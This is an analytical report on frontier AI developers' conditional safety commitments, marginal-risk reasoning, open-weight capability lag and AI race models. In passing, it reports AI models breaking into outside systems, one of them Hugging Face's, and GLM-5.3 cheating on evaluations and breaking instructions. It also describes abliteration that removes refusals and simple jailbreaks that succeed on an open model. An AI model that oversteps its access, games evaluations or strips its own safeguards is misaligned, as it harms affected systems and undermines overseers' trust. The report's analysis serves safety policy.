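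The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 80 percent of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99 percent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 85 percent and still be more protective, although 15 times as many attackers would get through. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on such matters, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

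OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework doesn't specify how much weight this factor gets, so a rival's poor safeguards could presumably make OpenAI more willing to release a model without formally changing its requirements, and therefore without the public acknowledgement that comes with such a change.

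An open-weight model would probably be the easiest case for OpenAI to confirm, because anyone can test it and its developer can't keep safeguards on copies that other people run. The judgement could still be difficult, as the example of GLM-5.3 shows. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity is to automate both finding and exploiting important software flaws. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from published fixes, so they showed much more about its ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them.

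### Is the clause still in force?

After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level but still linked to the April 2025 announcement. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

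As of 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards during research, internal use and release. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework by early December. The clause on lowering safeguards is probably still in force, but it is unknown whether a replacement will include it.

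### Google DeepMind and the European Code of Practice

Google DeepMind has reserved similar freedom with fewer conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether they did. The passage set no standard of evidence for such a decision and did not require the company to announce it. The company has since revised the framework, so anyone citing this provision should give its date.

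The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists market analysis, including the capabilities of other models on the market, among the ways to gather information for a risk assessment. This use of knowledge about rivals helps a company identify risks but doesn't justify accepting them.

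The Code also lets a company do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company may not need an independent outside evaluation. But the company must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards in detail, and must have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The reference will usually be one of the company's own earlier models, since rivals rarely share that much detail. A company can't use this provision to justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival with weaker ones.

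### When one more system adds little risk

The marginal argument works best for misuse. Suppose three equally capable systems are on sale, and a would-be attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting dangerous help from the first and a 5 percent chance from each of the others. If attackers know this and choose only one system, they will choose the first, and their chance of success will be 20 percent. That chance would stay the same if a developer released a fourth system at 5 percent, withdrew one of the 5 percent systems, or improved its safeguards to bring it down to 1 percent. Only improving or withdrawing the first system would lower it.

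This assumes that attackers stop after one try. If each of five systems has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and those chances are independent, then someone who tries all five succeeds with probability:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With four systems the figure would be 34 percent, so the fifth adds almost seven percentage points, even though its safeguards are as good as the others'. But if the same jailbreak works on either all five systems or none, the fifth adds nothing. A developer that wants to make the marginal argument should therefore test whether attackers who fail against other companies' models succeed against its own.

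The systems also have to be equivalent, and a leading model, by definition, has no equal. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases the most capable hacking model, it can argue only that attackers will soon be able to get the same help elsewhere, not that they already can. If followers need six months to catch up, the release allows roughly six months of attacks that would not otherwise have been possible yet. The argument that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere is much stronger for a follower's models or a leader's older ones.

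### When the risks add up

The argument is much weaker when harm comes from a system's own failure. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of losing control of a model in a way that causes a catastrophe. The number is purely illustrative. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

With four developers, the total risk would be 3.9 percent. The fifth therefore adds almost a full percentage point, so its marginal risk is nearly the same as its absolute risk. The 3.9 percent that the others already create doesn't excuse its own 1 percent. If all five halved their risk, the total would fall to about 2.5 percent. If none did and each faced the same 1 percent risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 40 percent.

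The events of 2026 fit this second pattern better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into outside systems, and neither company's incidents made the other's less likely. Developers use similar methods, so their failures may share causes. That would put the chance of at least one catastrophe below 4.9 percent, but a shared flaw could cause several systems to fail together, which might be worse than one failure.

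A new model might add little to the danger of biological misuse, because equivalent help is already available, but still add its full share to the danger that someone loses control of an AI system. A single overall rating of marginal risk in a landscape analysis would hide this difference, so developers should assess marginal risk separately for each threat.

### Compared with what?

Every argument about marginal risk depends on a baseline, and if that baseline moves with the market, risk can build up unnoticed. Suppose ten successive releases from various companies each raise attackers' chance of success by one percentage point over what the best system then available allowed. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the chance by ten points.

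OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by using fixed baselines for some of their danger thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a baseline such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the earlier example would count as a ten-point increase. The company uses the moving baseline only later, when it decides whether to go ahead.

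A marginal-risk analysis, as Anthropic defines it, takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems," but a rival's plans may not be unavoidable. If Anthropic goes ahead because OpenAI will, and OpenAI goes ahead because Anthropic will, each treats the other's decision as fixed even though its own decision affects it. Both arguments would fail if each company were willing to stop when the other did.

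### Who has to produce the evidence

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it leads applies only if there is "clear evidence" of the lead. When the evidence is poor, the commitment doesn't apply. A rule with the opposite burden of proof would require a delay unless there was clear evidence that a rival was close:

| Evidence about rivals | Delay only on clear evidence of a lead | Delay unless a rival is clearly close |
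|---|---|---|
| All clearly far behind | Delay | Delay |
| Unclear | No duty to delay | Delay |
| One clearly close | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

The middle row matters most, because developers hide their best models from one another. Anthropic knows how long it has held back its own models but not how long a rival has, so a two-month public lead may not be a real lead. Only a much larger public lead would rule out a close competitor, and such leads are rare.

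How much certainty to demand depends on which mistake is worse. Call the cost of rushing when no rival is close *H*, and the cost of delaying when one is close *D*. If *q* is the chance that a rival is close, a delay is the better choice when:

(1 − q) × H > q × D

Anthropic doesn't say how sure it must be. If "clear evidence" meant being 95 percent sure that nobody is close, *q* would have to fall to 5 percent before the company delayed. That rule would make sense only if a mistaken delay were at least 19 times as harmful as a mistaken rush. Perhaps it is, if a careless rival would take the lead. But then Anthropic should argue for this number, or something like it, rather than leave it implied by the phrase "clear evidence".

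The delay is also easier to end than to start, because Anthropic needs clear evidence to begin it but can stop as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic doesn't define "significant". If its lead were five months and it considered anything under two months insignificant, the delay would last three months at most, even if its safety argument wasn't ready.

By contrast, OpenAI's clause requires it to rigorously confirm that a rival has acted before lowering its own requirements, so poor evidence leaves them unchanged. As written, this is the more cautious rule, although OpenAI judges its own evidence.

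A company with Anthropic's policy also has little incentive to investigate whether it is ahead, because proof of a lead could oblige it to delay. The appendix does not require the company to look for that proof. Anthropic admits there that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it will use its best judgement. An outside reviewer could reduce this problem by publishing an estimate of Anthropic's lead and its confidence in that estimate.

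### The collective-action defence and its critics

Anthropic defends its approach as a response to a collective-action problem, in which companies can't achieve alone what they could achieve together. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It wants outside bodies to judge whether each frontier developer has made a good enough safety argument.

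Whether the defence works depends partly on how much safer a careful developer makes its rivals. Suppose the careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 5 percent chance. If both continue, the total risk is about 6 percent. If the careful developer leaves and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5 percent. Staying is therefore safer than leaving only if the careful developer reduces the rival's risk to below about 4 percent, a cut of roughly a fifth. It might do this by publishing safety research, setting an example, or persuading governments to act. If leaving would make the rival more reckless, a smaller cut would be enough.

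There is some evidence that developers copy good practice. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards were similar to those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But similarity between these documents doesn't prove that any developer reduced its risk, and companies can just as easily copy a rival that weakens its safeguards.

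Critics think that clauses like these legitimize a race to the bottom. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic promise, to slow down if every rival did, as "a pledge that never has to be kept," because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism also applies to the commitment that holds when all close competitors have strong safety measures, since one careless company is enough to cancel it. OpenAI's fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only stops OpenAI from falling to the other developer's level of safety. If several companies adopted the same clause, all of them could end up only slightly safer than the least safe developer.

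In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied by listing costly things the company had done, such as delaying Mythos, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled the company to make them. The reply is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but it doesn't answer the complaint about commitments, which concerns what the company is bound to do in the future.

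A stronger reply, from Williams and Freund, is that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, because other people might plan around a pause that never came. Conditional commitments also give rivals a reason to show that they are careful, since Anthropic promises to match them if they all do. This works only if the companies can verify one another's safeguards, and at present they mostly can't.

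In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Anthropic about the order of events. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter, and Mathur reports that Amodei estimates it at six to twelve months. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

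Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland and Amodei would both let a rival's behaviour affect the pace of development. But Lifland would pause first and resume only if China refused to cooperate, whereas Anthropic's policy lets it continue until it has clear evidence that it has time to wait.

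## How outside researchers and governments use the results

Lifland directs his proposal at the US government, which could in principle order a pause. Most outsiders who use tracking data can't change the pace of development and mainly want to know how long they have to prepare.

### Planning defences

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a rough deadline:

expected date = date a closed model first showed the ability + lag

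AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", is a good test of this formula. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had found open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking, so one of them should have completed the attack between August and November 2026.

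The first completion came slightly early. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, finished the attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, a few days before the window opened, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later released them. A careful forecaster might have missed by more, because AISI's seven-month figure would have given a date in November. That figure was the natural choice here because it came from network simulations, while AISI's four-month figure came from short tasks.

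Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models, though. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, and the best of those completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would get each step right about 93 percent of the time, and one that succeeds seven times in ten about 99 percent. A small difference in reliability on each step therefore makes a large difference over a long attack. The lower success rate may not protect against an attacker who can safely fail nine times.

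The date of a first completion also depends on luck. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has about a 35 percent chance of failing its first ten attempts. With slightly worse luck, the evaluators would have recorded no completion in July, and the August-to-November window would have looked fine. The average number of steps is a less dramatic but steadier measure.

### Why an average lag can fail for one ability

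A lag calculated from many tests is a kind of average, and a model can be well ahead of its average on one skill and behind on another. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show this in opposite directions:

| Model | Measure | Result | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | General ability, on the ECI | Level with the frontier of early March | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Full takeover in attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 of 41, against an average of 20 for the leading models | Not matched in July |
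| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Level with the frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Working attacks on the same engine | 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | About 4 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the index figure for GLM-5.3, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the count of attacks. Anyone relying on the index would have expected attacks of Mythos Preview's standard in October or November, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 had the reverse problem, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

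Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran the comparison between GLM-5.3 and its own model. Others have also found GLM-5.3 capable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks, although the model broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. The two Chrome rows come from different test set-ups, so the 50 successes are not comparable with the 20.

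AISI's lag also comes from abilities that predate April's jump, and followers may need more or less time for an unusually high step.

The software around a model, called a harness, can shorten the lag too. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, a US contractor, in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th of 18 models. With a harness built for attacks, it rivalled Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points. Booz Allen hasn't tested open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so defenders can't use its results to work out how many months to subtract from the lag.

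There may be no lag left on some narrow tasks. The security firm A Security planted flaws in a set of web applications and asked seven models to find them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent, more than any of the five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This is one vendor's result on one kind of work, and the firm used its own attack system and included no Anthropic model.

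### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic used an estimate of this kind to decide how to release Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company expected other models to gain the model's ability to build attacks, so it gave trusted defenders access first. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues thought comparable models had arrived.

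After a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it, and the fix protects only the people who install it. The number of vulnerabilities fixed on users' machines before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights would be a better measure of what the head start achieved. Z.ai added a little time by releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

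On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Adding the lag of four to seven months before open-weight models catch up gives a window of early January to early April 2027, so a defender who first heard of the result in December had between one and four months left. Counting from the announcement would give April to July, which is too late, because other developers don't wait for AISI to publish before they start catching up. The April abilities reached open-weight models near the early end of their window, so anyone whose repairs take months should plan for January.

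### Choosing which models to study

The lag also matters to safety researchers. Some of their experiments, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, require a model's weights, and most researchers can get weights only for open models. They therefore study models that are some months behind and hope that their findings also hold for the leading ones.

Kumari describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern behind refusals. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. Nobody outside Anthropic could try this on Claude, because abliteration requires changing the model's weights.

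In the same project, Fasano and colleagues tested whether one weakness carries over to closed models by trying simple methods of getting past safeguards on both companies' models. The methods worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time on GLM-5.3 and did not work on Claude with its safeguards on. A researcher who had studied only GLM-5.3 and concluded that simple methods get past frontier models' safeguards would have been wrong about Claude, at least on Anthropic's evidence.

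The difference may be because Claude itself resisted the attacks or because checks outside the model caught them. Closed developers can add such checks, including classifiers that scan requests, and can ban users. Repeating the test with the outside checks switched off would separate these explanations. This matters because a thief who stole the weights would get the model without those checks.

The time a study takes adds to the lag. If a team picks an open-weight model that is four months behind and takes eight months to finish and publish, the model will be a year behind by then. At the recent pace, that is about 14 ECI points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Findings that something is possible, such as weakening refusals by editing the weights, should stay true longer than findings that models can't do something.

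Open-weight models can differ from leading closed models in more than age. One trained on a leading model's answers may imitate its behaviour without sharing whatever produced it. Researchers can check whether a result is likely to transfer by repeating the experiment on several open-weight models from different developers and at different levels of ability. If the effect holds or grows as the models improve, it is worth asking a developer or a government institute to test for it in a leading closed model. An advantage of open-weight models for research is that no provider can change or withdraw them, so another team can repeat the work years later. Researchers studying the misuse of open-weight models have little need to show that their results apply to closed models.

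### Forecasting when AI could automate AI research

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, uses tracking data to estimate when AI could take over AI research. In a report on its own impact in 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes him as saying that the project used the ECI to work out the recent rate of software progress (gains in algorithmic efficiency), which is an input to its forecasting model.

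That input is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of software progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that automating AI research would take 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model (an invented figure), and that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. With threefold software progress, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and reach that level in 2.6 years. With sixtyfold progress, it would grow 300-fold a year and reach it in 1.2 years.

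The project also draws on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue. Time horizons give a date if we assume a rate of doubling and choose the length of task that would amount to automating research. Starting from 16 hours:

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 13 months | 23 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |

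The projected date depends as much on the choice of target as on the choice of trend, and nobody knows which target is right. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Coding speed-up matters because AI that accelerates research brings the later milestones forward. But coding is only part of the work, and researchers spend the rest of their time deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.6 times as fast (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

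Revenue is a useful measure because customers pay for useful work, not for benchmark scores. A forecaster might guess that AI able to automate research would earn a developer $1 trillion a year, then estimate when revenue will reach that level. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. It would reach $1 trillion a year in about 21 months at its latest growth rate, or in about 29 months if it tripled each year.

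This assumes that revenue and capability rise roughly together, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025, but from the second to the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annualized rate of less than fivefold. Annual totals and a single quarter aren't strictly comparable, but the slowdown is large, and capability did not slow in a similar way. In November the ECI record rose by more than the trend predicted. Anthropic was also short of chips that quarter, so its sales partly reflected how many customers it could serve.

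Comparing companies also suggests that revenue is a poor guide to capability. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, yet China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Errors in the revenue figures also shift the estimated date of research automation. The mistaken $70 billion figure for OpenAI was 40 percent too high, which shifts the date by almost four months if revenue triples each year. Revenue is good evidence that people find the models useful, but it is a poor measure of progress toward research automation and deserves less weight than direct measurements of AI's contribution to research.

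Even forecasters with excellent data can be wrong over a few months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Longer forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and not to optimise around a single date.

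### What governments could track

Governments could have better data than any outside forecaster, because they can compel companies to report. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments could also use outside audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

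He wants reports early because a finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. A government that learned of a dangerous model only at release would have few options left.

Barnett, like Sarma and colleagues, gives priority to measuring how much AI contributes to AI research. Sarma and colleagues want developers to start measuring this now, using standard formats so that they could share the results later. Since any one company may hesitate to go first, they suggest joint voluntary commitments or a government-run information exchange. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast, and propose that planners revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than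 half of AI research.

Whether a company has passed the 50 percent trigger depends on how work is measured. At Anthropic, agents were working six hours for every employee hour by August, or 86 percent of all hours worked. By that measure the company had already passed the trigger, although some of those hours were not research and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a senior scientist's. A regulator would have to define the measure before companies reported it, or each company would choose its own.

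Barnett is more pessimistic about triggers in general. He argues that benchmarks miss important abilities, that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk, and that we may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He therefore wants governments to build the means to restrain AI development now, without waiting for a clear signal. This is a strong argument for preparations that impose little burden, such as reporting rules and chip tracking. It is a weaker guide to when to impose burdensome restrictions, because governments still need some evidence to choose the moment, and an imperfect trigger is better than none.

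Barnett also wants governments to follow progress abroad, partly to notice when a rival nears a dangerous threshold. Governments already do this for released models. Besides the US and UK work on Kimi K3, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

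Foreign governments can learn less about a model before its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Foreign governments cannot test models that Chinese developers don't release at all. For those models, Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do. Each would have to trust the other's account or find a way to check it.

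### Has tracking changed a decision?

Most of the evidence that people use tracking data comes from the trackers themselves. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before. A citation shows that an author found a number worth quoting, but not that anyone acted differently because of it.

Epoch AI also asked people how its research had helped them. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, which funds AI governance work, said that Epoch's reports often supplied values for an analysis meant to inform grants. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said that a report on Germany's AI compute, which informed conversations with senior policymakers, relied heavily on Epoch's data. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the company applied the method behind the ECI to its internal models, which "supports a wide variety of decision-making".

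These people describe real uses, but none of them names a decision that would have been different without the results. Epoch AI chose which answers to print, and the document that contains them also asks for $3 million in donations. Google DeepMind had commissioned the paper that introduced the method, so its use of the results was unsurprising. Payment is a better sign than citation that a client means to use the work, and Epoch AI's paying clients in 2025 included the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

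To show that tracking had an effect, we would want to know what a decision-maker believed beforehand, what the data changed, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The Zero Energy result comes closest to providing this, since AISI's failed prediction shows what its staff expected. When the result came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued new warnings, telling organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking old systems offline if they can't be maintained.

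The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. So the test probably changed the timing and force of the NCSC's advice but not its content. Haigh was also careful about what the test had proved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders, that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended.

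The warning's effect on safety depends on organisations that don't have to follow it. The NCSC could check for an effect by comparing how quickly they fixed serious flaws in the months before and after 1 December. It would need a comparison group, or at least the earlier trend, because a large attack in the news could prompt the same repairs.

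## Whether knowing more about rivals makes the race safer

Developers read the same published results as the people who defend computer networks. A hospital can use an estimate of the lag between models to plan its repairs, and OpenAI can use the same estimate to judge how close its competitors are. If they are very close, it may decide to test less and release sooner. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races formally, and in some of their models everyone would be safer knowing less.

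### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made the best-known argument of this kind. They imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins.
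4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. With µ at 3, a strong team can be so far ahead that a weak one can't catch up even by dropping them all. With µ at 0.1, almost any team can win by taking slightly more risk than the others.

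Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this for three states of knowledge, with *n* teams:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability, with a gap of Δ between the top two | Δ / *e* |

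To see where the last formula comes from, suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. The follower would take that risk, because a nearly 40 percent chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower can't win even with no precautions.

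### A race between two teams

With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Learning about a rival doubles the danger when the teams are close and removes it when they are far apart. On average, the two effects nearly cancel out. Most of the increase in danger from 25 to 52 percent happens when teams learn their own capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks than a team that knows nothing and has an even chance of winning.

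Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can test their own models, so much of that ignorance has gone. A tracker can mainly affect what they know about one another, and whether this adds to the danger depends on the other numbers in the model:

| µ | Enmity | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
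|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% | 30% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the first race safer but doubles the danger in the third. In the third race, teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, any two teams that are close will take risks, even if both are strong, and close teams are much more common than two weak ones.

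### When the better team can lose

The model assumes that the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a probability:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. Suppose two states are equally capable and one of them lowers its safety level by 0.2. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent, which is hardly worth the danger. If *m* is 6, the chance rises to 77 percent, and if *m* is 20, to 98 percent.

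In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, publishing both states' capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. So the danger that Armstrong and his co-authors found in knowing about rivals appears only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. As in the earlier results, states that know nothing are always at least as safe as states that know only their own capabilities.

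Nobody can measure *m* for AI. The top model on the ECI changes often and no company has won outright, which suggests that a lead of a few weeks does little to decide the race. But if models come to do most AI research, a small lead could quickly grow into a large one, and publishing developers' capabilities would be more dangerous than it is now.

The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive in a similar way. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States put enormous resources into building one, and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

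### The missile gap

The same paper discusses a race that began with a wrong estimate. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. That year the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans called this supposed lead the missile gap, and the United States hurried to close it.

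The United States learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, largely from photographs taken by its first spy satellites. By then it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Soviet Union had decided against a build-up in 1958.

Emery-Xu and colleagues may be too hopeful in thinking that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by sharing credible figures about its missiles. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built over 95 percent of them after learning that it was ahead. By then it had production lines and military plans that didn't depend on the original estimate. Correct information might have helped more in 1957, before the United States committed the money.

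Accurate information can also start a race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and everyone could see that it worked. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but the United States hurried after the launch and put up its own satellite within four months.

AI companies have some of Khrushchev's reasons to exaggerate, since a reputation for being ahead attracts investors and staff. But outsiders can test a model on the day it is released, whereas the United States could not inspect Soviet missile bases. More importantly, the United States was actually ten times ahead, while the leading American AI developers are close to one another. Accurate tracking will therefore confirm these developers' fears more often than it dispels them.

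The comparison works better between countries. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a few months to more than a year. A US official who believed the two were level when China was a year behind would be overestimating a rival, as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles. Models that companies keep for internal use are as hard to count from outside as those missiles were.

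### More competitors, more chips and more pressure

Several findings about AI races concern the effects of competition and would hold even if companies' knowledge of one another never changed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Adding firms makes each one spend a larger share on speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely.

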